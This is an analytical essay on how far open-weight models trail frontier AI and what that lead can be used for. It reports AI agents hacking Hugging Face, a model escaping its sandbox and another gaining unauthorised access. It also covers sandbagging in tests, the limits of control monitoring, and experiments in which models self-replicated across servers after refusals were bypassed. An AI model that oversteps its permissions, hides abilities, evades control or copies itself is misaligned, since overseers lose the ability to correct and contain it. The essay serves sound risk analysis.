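Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) independently reaches a similar conclusion. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Based on patchy evidence, the essay estimates that distillation could let a developer get close to the frontier's broad abilities with several times less computing, but probably not ten times less. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller Qwen models, this reduced the computing needed several-fold on one set of science questions and more than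 a hundredfold on a set of mathematics problems. Smaller models also learned less. On a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, its 32-billion-parameter student 72.6% and its 1.5-billion-parameter student 28.9%.

Experiments with small models also show uneven gains. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on worked solutions from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. It scored between 52% and 55% on school-level problems, compared with 3% for a version trained only on questions and answers. On harder competition problems, the worked solutions raised its score from 11% to at most 16%.

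Distillation can produce large gains on a narrow task. *PassNet* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,899 examples of Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing code that makes other AI software run faster. The Qwen model's score rose from 0.139 to 0.371, close to the frontier score of 0.410. Distillation could therefore give an open-weight model one dangerous skill well before it catches up in general.

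Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, thinks distillation is becoming less important. In *How distillation is used today*, he writes that developers mainly use a stronger model's outputs to start teaching their own model a new kind of task. They then put it through a long period of reinforcement learning, which now accounts for more of the final result. The strongest model is also often not the best one to distill from. He thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late for its outputs to have contributed much to Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly argues that distillation helps but is far from the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to distillation would be a temporary setback, worst for the independent companies.

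It's possible to turn these estimates into months very roughly. If the frontier's effective compute grows 11.4-fold a year, as Fogelson and colleagues assume, a developer with k times less of it is behind by:

months = 12 × ln(k) / ln(11.4)

A tenfold disadvantage then produces a lag of about 11 months, and a threefold saving from distillation recovers about five of them. The remaining six months are within the range of measured lags. This match suggests that stopping distillation completely would lengthen the lag by months, not years. It doesn't prove that distillation is responsible, because copied methods and efficient engineering could account for the same five months.

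### Copied methods and larger training runs

Developers can also copy a method without copying a model's outputs. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one.

Copying can shorten the lag but is unlikely to end it. Epoch AI points out that a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would still have to train a new model, which might take three months. The leaders would keep improving in the meantime, and they also learn from the methods that DeepSeek and others publish.

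Chinese training runs have grown too. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has almost twice as many parameters as DeepSeek V4 Pro. But scaling01 mentions rumours that Mythos has about 10 trillion, more than three times as many as K3, and reports that several American companies are working on models of that size. If so, Moonshot may have matched the size of the leaders' previous generation of models as they moved to the next.

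### Chips

A chip shortage limits how far Chinese developers can go in this direction. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire noted that DeepSeek admitted it lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers. American officials said DeepSeek had trained the model on smuggled Nvidia chips. McGuire believes that fully cutting off China's access to American chips, models and chipmaking tools would give the United States a lead of years.

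Epoch AI expects that the gap probably won't narrow much over the next two or three years, because American companies are building enormous data centres while export controls hold Chinese companies back. It is less sure about the long run, which depends a lot on how quickly China learns to make its own chips and how many its companies can smuggle or rent. Frontier companies' revenue helps pay for their data centres. According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), that revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026.

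Under the theory of converging scores, chip limits only delay a developer wherever a fixed level of ability is enough, because better algorithms and hardware eventually let it reach that level with few chips. Chip limits can maintain a lasting gap only in abilities where being further ahead always helps.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The leaders may also widen the gap by using their own models for research. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

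Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. This estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. METR thinks the difference could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause.

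Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the conclusion. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers, so it evidently believes that they don't yet know some of what it has learned.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. She works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment.

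1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing. If computing grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of labour, so labour has to become about four to nine times as productive.
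3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes even more help from AI, maybe a tenfold increase in labour by now.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which is close to Cotra's estimate. Both figures are very rough.

This widens the gap only to the extent that trailing developers can't do the same. They can use released models in their research, including the leaders' models where they have access, but not the leaders' unreleased ones. They also have less computing power to run experiments and large numbers of agents. Epoch AI expects this disadvantage in computing power to matter much more in the next few years, even if the ratio between the two sides stays the same.

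So far, the lag in months hasn't clearly grown. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell between 2025 and mid-2026. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. If the leaders have been improving much faster, the best trailing developers must have sped up by a similar factor to keep the lag this short.

### The same lag, a larger gap

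A lag that stays constant in months covers more progress when progress is faster. Suppose open-weight models are four months behind when the leaders double their pace. A year later, the leaders have made as much progress as they would have made in 24 months at the old pace. The gap then depends on how the trailing developers respond:

| What trailing developers do | Gap, in months of progress at the old pace | Lag in months |
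|---|---|---|
| Double their own pace at once | 4 | 2 |
| Follow the leaders' path four months later | 8 | 4 |
| Keep their old pace | 16 | 8 |

Recent measurements look most like the second row, where the lag hasn't changed but the difference in capability has doubled. A defender with the leading model then has a larger advantage over an open-weight model, but no extra time before open-weight models reach any given level. In the third row, the usual measure of the lag understates how long catching up will take, because the trailing models match what the leaders could do eight months ago but will need another 16 months to reach the leaders' present level.

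Mozilla's analysis of METR's time-horizon data doesn't fit any of these rows, because it found open models improving faster than closed ones. The horizon doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Open models lagged by about 4.4 months, which meant the best closed model could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open model could. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. A ceiling can't explain the convergence, because the time horizon doesn't have one. But the 11-month forecast extrapolates past trends, as Dborin's did, and deserves similar caution.

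### Decisions to publish or withhold

Companies can also change the gap by choosing which models' weights to release. Bloomberg reported that in November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it described as a rival to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, without releasing the weights. If Moonshot and DeepSeek did the same, open-weight models would fall further behind even if Chinese AI as a whole did not.

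Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in 2024, but the company then moved towards closed ones. It has since published Muse Spark Open, whose licence requires a separate agreement from large companies that sell access to it (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*).

New American releases haven't narrowed the overall gap so far. Amazon's Ergo came out well behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, and some American developers learn from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model. If an American company at the frontier published the weights of its best model, the lag would disappear in a day, which no trend line could predict.

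### Models that stay inside the company

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch. Nobody outside the company can test such a model, so a public index can't show how far open-weight models trail it.

Companies have held models back for varying lengths of time. Cloutier and colleagues say that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, as they assume, about 114 days passed before the public could use its close relative, Claude Fable 5. Some Anthropic employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it.

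The shorter wait of 114 days may still have hidden as much progress as GPT-4's did. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, 114 days contain as much progress as about 217 days did before, which is almost exactly the length of GPT-4's wait.

Delaying a model's release can also increase the lead. Competitors can't distil a model they can't use, while its developer can use it for research. In July scaling01 suspected that Kimi K3 looked close to the frontier partly because Anthropic and OpenAI were withholding stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the start of September, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it 64 days later. If Fable 5.1 had already finished training by mid-July, as scaling01 presumed, the true lag was at least 110 days.

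## What a lead of some months can be used for

A lag lowers the risk only if somebody uses the time well. Because problems show up in closed models first, the rest of the world could prepare for them. Frontier companies could find ways to fix misaligned models, and open-weight developers could adopt those fixes. Well-behaved leading models could also protect people against weaker, misaligned ones.

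Any of these uses can fail while the others work. Defence could succeed even if open-weight developers ignored every warning and copied nothing, but it requires leading models that people can trust to carry it out.

### Defence by stronger models

Alexander's argument about takeover in *Open Questions On Open Weights* depends mostly on defence. He supposes that the big companies have aligned their models and that open-weight models are still dangerous. With a lead of about six months, the closed models could warn people, prepare for the danger and plan a strategy before the open-weight models caught up. He expects defenders to keep the advantage even after that. He doesn't explain why, but he notes that people with open weights can use a model but can't improve on it as a frontier company can.

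The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the leading models are aligned, and Alexander himself says that nobody knows how to align AI yet. If the leading models are misaligned too, the six-month lead is of little use, because the models in charge of the defence would be part of the threat.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, defended a version with a weaker condition in a comment on Dickson's 2025 post about using stronger models to defend against misaligned ones. He thinks the world is better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, have controlled or aligned their models, even if others are building misaligned AI without safeguards. The safer models can defend against attacks from the misaligned ones and compete with them for resources and in capabilities and safety research.

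The word "controlled" matters because control techniques are meant to stop a model from doing serious damage even if it is misaligned. A company could therefore use a model it doesn't trust to look for security flaws or watch a network. This is a much weaker requirement than Alexander's assumption. But control usually works by limiting what a model can do and having someone check its actions, and a defender facing a fast attack may have to act before anyone can check. The more freedom the model needs for defence, the closer Shlegeris's condition gets to Alexander's. Shlegeris claimed only that such a world is better than one where no developer has safe models, not that the defence would be enough.

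Dickson's 2026 post, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, criticizes Kokotajlo's more ambitious idea, in which an army of superintelligences would find most people who tried to do damage with an open-weight model. Dickson says this would require monitoring most users of open models worldwide, with military force as a backup, and would have to be ready by about 2028. He doesn't think one country could impose that on the others even if it had the technology, and few AI leaders say publicly that they want it. He also worries that the danger could arrive before the defense, since leading models can already give some help with biological weapons and the army of superintelligences doesn't exist yet.

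I think this is a good objection to defence by surveillance, but plenty of defence doesn't involve watching anybody.

 

One use for the lead is repairing software. The agents that broke into Hugging Face got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. OpenAI (2026) reported that flaw to the program's maker, along with others that its models found during the review. An open-weight model that looks for the same flaws next year will fail wherever people have installed the update.

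A lead of six months is too short to prepare for other attacks, because the defences can take years to build. A commenter under *Six thoughts on AI safety*, a LessWrong post which argues that humanity could survive a misaligned superintelligence, objected that aligned AIs would have to be able to counter every dangerous technology a misaligned one might use. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei fears that capable models could quickly turn viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while defending against them would take years even if all went well.

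Defenders also need access to the better models. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that Hugging Face had to analyse the attack with an open-weight model because safety restrictions prevented it from using commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The attacking agents were running on some of the most capable models in the world with those restrictions reduced. Willison called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access through a programme for trusted defenders, but this came too late to help during the attack.

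### Whether companies report trouble

Warnings depend first on models revealing that they are misaligned. Alexander expects a superintelligence planning a takeover to hide this until it was ready to strike. If so, there would be no warning. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, gives a reason for more hope. A model that expects its developer to replace it within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance of winning. Such early attempts would be more likely to fail, and people could learn from them.

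In a 2025 post, Dickson raised four objections that apply even if such an attempt happens: the company may not report it, experts may not agree that it is serious, some developers may publish their models anyway, and governments have not committed to stopping them. Later events make it possible to test each objection at least partly.

Dickson pointed out that even Anthropic, whose reporting commitments he thought were probably the strongest, promised only to publish summaries about models it had deployed. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was still in development. OpenAI did report the attack one day after connecting its agents to it. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack and gone to the authorities, so Mowshowitz gives OpenAI only "nonzero credit" in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*.

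Incidents without an angry victim are better evidence of what companies disclose voluntarily. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, describes two. The day before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI revealed that it had shut down another internal deployment after a model escaped its sandbox. In April, Anthropic disclosed that an internal deployment of Mythos had gained unauthorised access, which the company realised after a researcher received an email from the model. So Dickson was too pessimistic if he meant that companies would report nothing. However, an OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while", which suggests that outsiders had heard about only some of them.

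The law doesn't fill this gap. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to disclose critical safety incidents, but Booth reports that this covers only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to disclose what its agents did. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure, and blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the weaker version the governor signed. These laws mostly let companies decide whether to disclose the most useful warnings, which come before anybody gets hurt.

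Even an honest company can use up much of the lead before it says anything. An OpenAI team noticed the agents' message board in late May. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its own part on 21 July. OpenAI's full findings came out on 26 August, about three months after the first sighting, which is half of a six-month lead. OpenAI has since told staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This should shorten the first part of the delay, but it doesn't affect how soon outsiders hear about an incident.

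### Agreement on what a warning means

Dickson's doubts about expert agreement drew on Shlegeris, who had watched people fail to agree on what a California bill said and didn't expect them to do better on harder questions. The reaction to the Hugging Face attack was somewhat better. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first understood the attack mainly as a security problem and only later recognised that misaligned strategies had driven it. By late August it was calling the attack a "warning shot". Some people played the attack down, for reasons that include the missing guardrails, a possibly botched test environment and the long history of AIs cheating on benchmarks. Alexander goes through these reasons in *The Hugging Face Incident* and thinks they miss the point.

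People who agree that an incident is a warning may still disagree on what to do about it. The attack was used to argue both for tighter control of model weights and for publishing more of them. OpenAI responded by monitoring its models more closely and restricting access to their weights. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, took the attack as proof that AI safety needs openness and broad access to AI for every defender.

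In response to the warning, OpenAI locked away the model responsible and temporarily stopped reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing to release. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said it was "a good time to slow down", in an interview that Mowshowitz quotes. Training of Astra stopped for two weeks, and a larger run stayed on hold. This is roughly what people hope a company will do with its lead, but if trailing developers keep working, a two-week pause can shorten that lead by two weeks.

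### Releases and the American debate

Dickson expected some developers to publish their weights whatever happened at the frontier, and pointed out that one is enough. Releases have continued, with Moonshot publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November and Amazon publishing Ergo's in December. The attack didn't turn OpenAI against open weights either. Two days after the disclosure, its president, Greg Brockman, made clear that he didn't support banning Chinese open models, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026).

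This doesn't prove Dickson right. Nobody has shown that either of those models would behave like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and a developer that saw such behaviour in its own model might not release it. But a rival that saw the same behaviour could still choose to release its model.

The American government has come closest to restricting open-weight models, but has backed away each time. In 2025, officials considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that colleagues who didn't want regulation to stifle innovation blocked that plan and others like it. After Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the makers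 of Chinese open models. They shelved these ideas after an outcry from Silicon Valley, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

By the autumn, the proposals had become much milder. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In November the administration was considering whether to make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese AI, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The government was therefore still discussing how to discourage the use of Chinese models four months after the attack, which is as long as some estimates of the whole lag between open-weight and frontier models.

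So far this supports Dickson's fourth objection, but it isn't a clean test, because the debate was mostly about China, hacking and the copying of American technology, and hardly touched on misalignment. The closest it came was a finding by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party that Chinese models' behaviour can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may miss. Governments haven't weighed a clear warning about loss of control from open weights and decided to ignore it. They might respond faster to such a warning, particularly if it came from an incident that did more damage than the Hugging Face attack.

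A ban on American companies using Chinese models would also have limited effect. Amodei argues that it wouldn't stop misuse, because the people who want to do harm are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His argument is weaker for misalignment, which can cause harm without anyone intending it. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere among the firms using Chinese open-weight models, for work such as customer assistance and coding. A misaligned agent could cause an accident at companies like these, so a ban could prevent some accidents. But it wouldn't affect the same weights running in other countries, and Dickson expects companies to move the work abroad if only some governments impose rules.

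### Whether repair travels

A company can repair a misaligned model by changing its training, or it can use better instructions, monitors and permissions with the model, but only the changes from training are stored in the weights.

OpenAI introduced new training and monitoring after the Hugging Face attack. It is building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and to stay within their original permissions during long tasks even if they come across exposed passwords. It now monitors the chains of thought of every model at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above whenever the model uses tools in training or evaluation. Moonshot or DeepSeek could copy the training and publish weights that benefit from it. They could also copy the monitoring to help prevent accidents on their own machines, but they can't make anyone who downloads the weights monitor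 the model.

There is little direct evidence of how much open-weight developers adopt other companies' fixes. Dickson says many of them have typically built in few significant guardrails. Gray Swan's cheating rates are consistent with this, but some closed models did as badly as the open-weight ones or worse, so fixes may spread slowly between companies in general. Developers have also had little time to adopt OpenAI's new training, which it described only briefly in late August. Another developer would have to build its own version and then train a model with it.

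Customers don't want agents that cheat or delete their files, so open-weight developers have a commercial reason to copy any method that prevents this. But for the same reason, a frontier company with a better method has something to gain by keeping it secret. Alignment methods would spread best if companies treated them differently from their other research and published them in enough detail to copy.

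Repairs then have to survive any changes users make to the model. A criminal has a reason to retrain a model until it stops refusing. But hardly anyone wants an agent that lies to them about its work, so most users have no reason to deliberately undo an alignment repair.

They could still break one by accident, since fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make a model misbehave in unrelated areas. Dickson sees no evidence that new training methods will withstand fine-tuning. Amodei is more hopeful and mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on "modular training strategies" that might make open-weight models safer. If this means keeping dangerous knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can leave out, it would help more with misuse than with misaligned aims. For now, repairing a model seems likely to help people who run it much as its developer released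 it, but to give much weaker assurance about modified versions.

### Testing before release

In his July statement, Amodei proposes requiring all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to undergo safety testing before release that covers hacking, biology and alignment. He supports industry proposals to apply this requirement to models from any country and exempt less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities. He wants the test results to determine whether open models pose a greater risk, and says Anthropic has never advocated banning them.

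Mandatory testing would answer several of Dickson's objections. Outsiders would no longer depend on a company to volunteer bad news about a model it was about to release, and testers would have to decide in advance what counts as a serious warning. The American framework of August 2026 does much less. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that companies can choose to submit closed models for review, and that the framework, which the White House doesn't plan to publish, may not be read as restricting open models after their release. A person familiar with the discussions said that companies cooperate to stay on good terms with the government, and that "China doesn't care about that."

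Amodei accepts that testing would only work if it were global and included the Chinese government, because even one untested model with public weights can be used anywhere. He thinks this may be possible, since China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI. A similar argument applies to loss of control, which would threaten the country that built the model as well as its rivals. But governments would have to agree on how to measure alignment, which is harder than agreeing on a hacking test. It is clear whether a model has broken into a network, but a model may behave well in an alignment test only because it recognised the test.

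Some testing is possible without any agreement. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3's hacking ability shortly before its weights came out, and Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a service for 12 days before publishing the weights. Outsiders can use a gap like that to look for signs of misalignment, though 12 days isn't long and they can't stop the release if they find any.

A test at release also comes too late for some accidents. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a release test would not have applied to it. Booth reports that no law governs the security of models that companies use internally. For open-weight models, a release test is the last one that can keep the weights from spreading, but it may come too early because it can't cover versions that other people haven't made yet.

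## When a trailing model is dangerous in its own right

Some dangers depend on what a model can do, regardless of how far ahead other models are. For example, a model needs a certain level of skill to keep itself running on hijacked computers. The lag only postpones such a danger unless people use the time to make computers harder to break into.

### Greenblatt's release thresholds

In his June 2025 post on open-weight releases, Greenblatt suggested that publishing weights will probably become net harmful once models can make algorithmic progress in AI perhaps 1.5 times as fast, or can replicate and adapt autonomously. He wasn't sure that anyone should campaign against releases even then, partly because he guessed that companies and governments wouldn't want to publish such capable models, though he added that they might underestimate a model's capabilities.

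METR watches for much the same two abilities. In its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR thought the risk of takeover was probably low if AI systems lack both, though there might be other paths to it. For research, METR's threshold is AI that makes researchers more than ten times as fast, which is higher than Greenblatt's. If progress scales with the square root of labour, as Cotra assumes, a tenfold speedup would make algorithms improve about three times as fast.

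The leading companies have probably passed a speedup of 1.5 times already, judging by METR's later finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by then.

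The inference takes more steps for open-weight models. If they trail by six to nine months on long tasks, they will match Anthropic's July models between January and April 2027. If research ability follows the broad indexes instead, they may already match them, since Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 on one of those indexes. Developers may also find it hard to tell when their models reach that level. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

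Greenblatt states the research threshold as an absolute level, but the harm from crossing it depends partly on what other developers already have. Anthropic's speed also comes from its staff and computers, which others can't get by downloading a model. A published model that speeds up research 1.5 times would mostly help trailing developers catch up and let more people do AI research without safeguards. It would hardly affect the fastest pace in the world if the leaders already had something better. The replication threshold is much closer to absolute, because an escaped model doesn't have to be more capable than other models to copy itself onto a badly protected server.

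### What replication tests have found

METR calls this ability rogue replication and includes evading shutdown in its definition. In the November 2025 evaluation, it thought that models developed over the next six months were very unlikely to manage this. Its pessimistic projection was that by April 2026 OpenAI's models would complete software tasks of about 13 hours half the time, and it expected them to do worse in the real world, where police and fraud investigators would be working against them. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, close to the pessimistic projection. The six months ended in May, so METR's conclusion doesn't cover today's models.

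AISI tests the separate skills a model would need to replicate itself, using tasks that Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues developed in *RepliBench*. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tasks, and two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time by the summer of 2025. The models did best on simplified versions of tasks that involved getting money and computers, but they struggled to copy themselves onto the computers and stay there.

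Newer models are better at copying AI agents onto other machines. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to break into a server, install a complete working copy of an AI agent on it and check that the copy answered questions. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Weights | Working copies |
|---|---|---|
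| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Open | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Closed | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 29 of 36 (81%) |

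The paper is dated 7 May, so a small open-weight model had matched GPT-5.4 within about two months, but none had come near Opus 4.6. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the closed models had no access to their own weights and copied Qwen's instead. They also worked as single agents, while the open-weight models passed the copying on to a second agent.

The copies could also copy themselves. The researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once on a rented machine in Canada, and it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. Each copy broke into the next machine through a different kind of flaw.

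These were easy targets, though. Each had one simple flaw, no other defences, and login details for the whole server stored where the agent could find them. The agents also knew where to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in the real world would be finding servers that have suitable chips and that current open-weight models can break into.

Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at Anthropic, looked at household devices instead in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They found that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will reach GLM-5.2's level on these tests by the end of 2026. A model in that size range, Qwen3.6-27B, had already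 copied itself in Air and colleagues' experiment, but onto powerful servers, which are much easier to run a model on than a television box.

*Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) reports that critics replied that the experiments were simplified, ran the controlling model elsewhere and didn't show self-replication. The second objection matters because when a model in a data centre installs copies on weak devices, that doesn't show the copies could run there and install more. But it doesn't apply to the chain from Canada to India, where each copy ran on the machine it had just taken over and launched the next attack from there.

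A narrower test also found a difference between small and large models. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) asked models to write a self-replicating program and checked whether the program still worked in the second generation. Five flagship models succeeded, as did Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, but all 18 of the smaller or compressed models that the researchers ran on their own machines failed. Writing such a program is only a small part of surviving outside human control.

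On this evidence, open-weight models can replicate when conditions are easy. None of these tests shows a model adapting while people try to stop it, or covering its own costs for months, so Greenblatt's threshold for replication *and* adaptation is at most half met. Frontier models are probably closer to meeting it. The simulated company network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into was a far harder target than a server with one simple flaw. If open-weight models are six to nine months behind at this kind of hacking, someone could publish one with comparable ability by the summer of 2027. That date is an extrapolation, and an escaped model would need other abilities besides hacking.

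Companies' own rules have become less strict about autonomous replication. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy once listed it among the abilities that trigger stronger safeguards, and that the 2026 version drops it. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays releases. An open-weight developer that copied either policy wouldn't have to delay releasing a model just because the model could replicate autonomously.

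### Abilities that appear after release

Weights are very hard to recall, even if the developer shares them with only a few people. In Dickson's example, Meta gave an early Llama model to selected researchers in 2023, and within a week somebody had posted the weights online for anyone to download.

A published model can become more capable after its release. Under Dickson's 2025 post, one commenter suggested that developers should stop releasing open models just before they become capable of full autonomous replication and adaptation. Another commenter thought this wouldn't be enough, citing Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. In February 2025, other researchers published just 1,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning. The commenter argued that anyone could now cheaply turn the old Llama model into a reasoning model by fine-tuning it on these examples. This method didn't exist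 when Meta released the weights, so a test at the time would have missed the capabilities it could bring out.

That commenter wanted policymakers to consider how much computing power went into a model, or how well it predicts text, because these are better guides to what people might eventually get it to do. The first commenter thought policymakers might accept computing power as a measure but doubted they would ever adopt text prediction.

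AISI has measured a related effect from scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and break a job into steps. In late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate on a set of software problems by almost 40% over the strongest model with a minimal scaffold. For a long time, each new model with a minimal scaffold failed to match the best agent built on the previous generation of models. The gap has since narrowed, but AISI can't tell whether it will stay narrow.

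The replication results above probably leave room for this kind of improvement. Air and colleagues neither fine-tuned a model to replicate nor tailored their software to a particular open-weight model. Once an agent had handed over the copying, most failures came from running out of space in the context window or from transfers that took too long. Better software could fix both problems without changing the weights.

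New releases usually make improvements to old models less important. DeepSeek's R1 was already public and cheaper to run when the reasoning examples came out, as the second commenter acknowledged, so few people had reason to improve the old Llama model. Such improvements would matter much more if releases stopped. If governments banned new open-weight models after a serious incident, for example, people would still have the earlier ones and more reason to work on them. A halt just before the dangerous level could therefore come too late, and it would need a safety margin as large as the gains people might find afterwards.

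A model might also hide an ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. One reader of Greenblatt's post thought this was the main way open weights at the 2025 level could lead to extinction. In that scenario, a powerful model underperforms in its developer's tests, the developer publishes it, and it starts replicating. AISI found that some models can sandbag when told to, including open-weight models several generations behind the frontier. It also searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for models reasoning about sandbagging unprompted, and found none. That is reassuring about the models it tested, the ones available in 2025, but the search could have missed a model that kept such a plan out of its written reasoning.

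### Operators who take no precautions

Researchers who study AI control mostly assume that the operator wants to stay in control. Shlegeris said this about his own work in a comment on Dickson's post. He studies techniques developers could use to reduce the risk, so he has to imagine a developer who is trying to reduce it, and he isn't sure that all developers will try.

Anyone can operate an open-weight model, including people like the developer who told ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. Based on that case, Dickson expects that if a use of AI agents is possible, someone will try it, however destructive it is.

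A model's own propensity to replicate matters less when a user can supply the motive. AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously by the end of 2025. Models have tried in contrived settings, and Air and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which more than half of the tested models attempted it under operational pressure when they had access to the necessary computers. But in Air and colleagues' own tests, a person supplied the motive in the prompt. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of its 124 first-stage runs, and the researchers could get past such refusals by describing the task as a hacking exercise or a safety test. If a million people download a model and one in 100,000 of them wants it to spread, there will be about ten attempts, even if the model would never try on its own initiative.

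Whether to call this misuse or misalignment depends partly on timing. Suppose a criminal launches a self-copying agent to steal money and is arrested a week later. The agent's spread begins as misuse, because the criminal wants it. After the arrest it becomes a loss of control, because nobody is directing the copies as they keep breaking into computers to stay running, and they may go after targets the criminal never had in mind.

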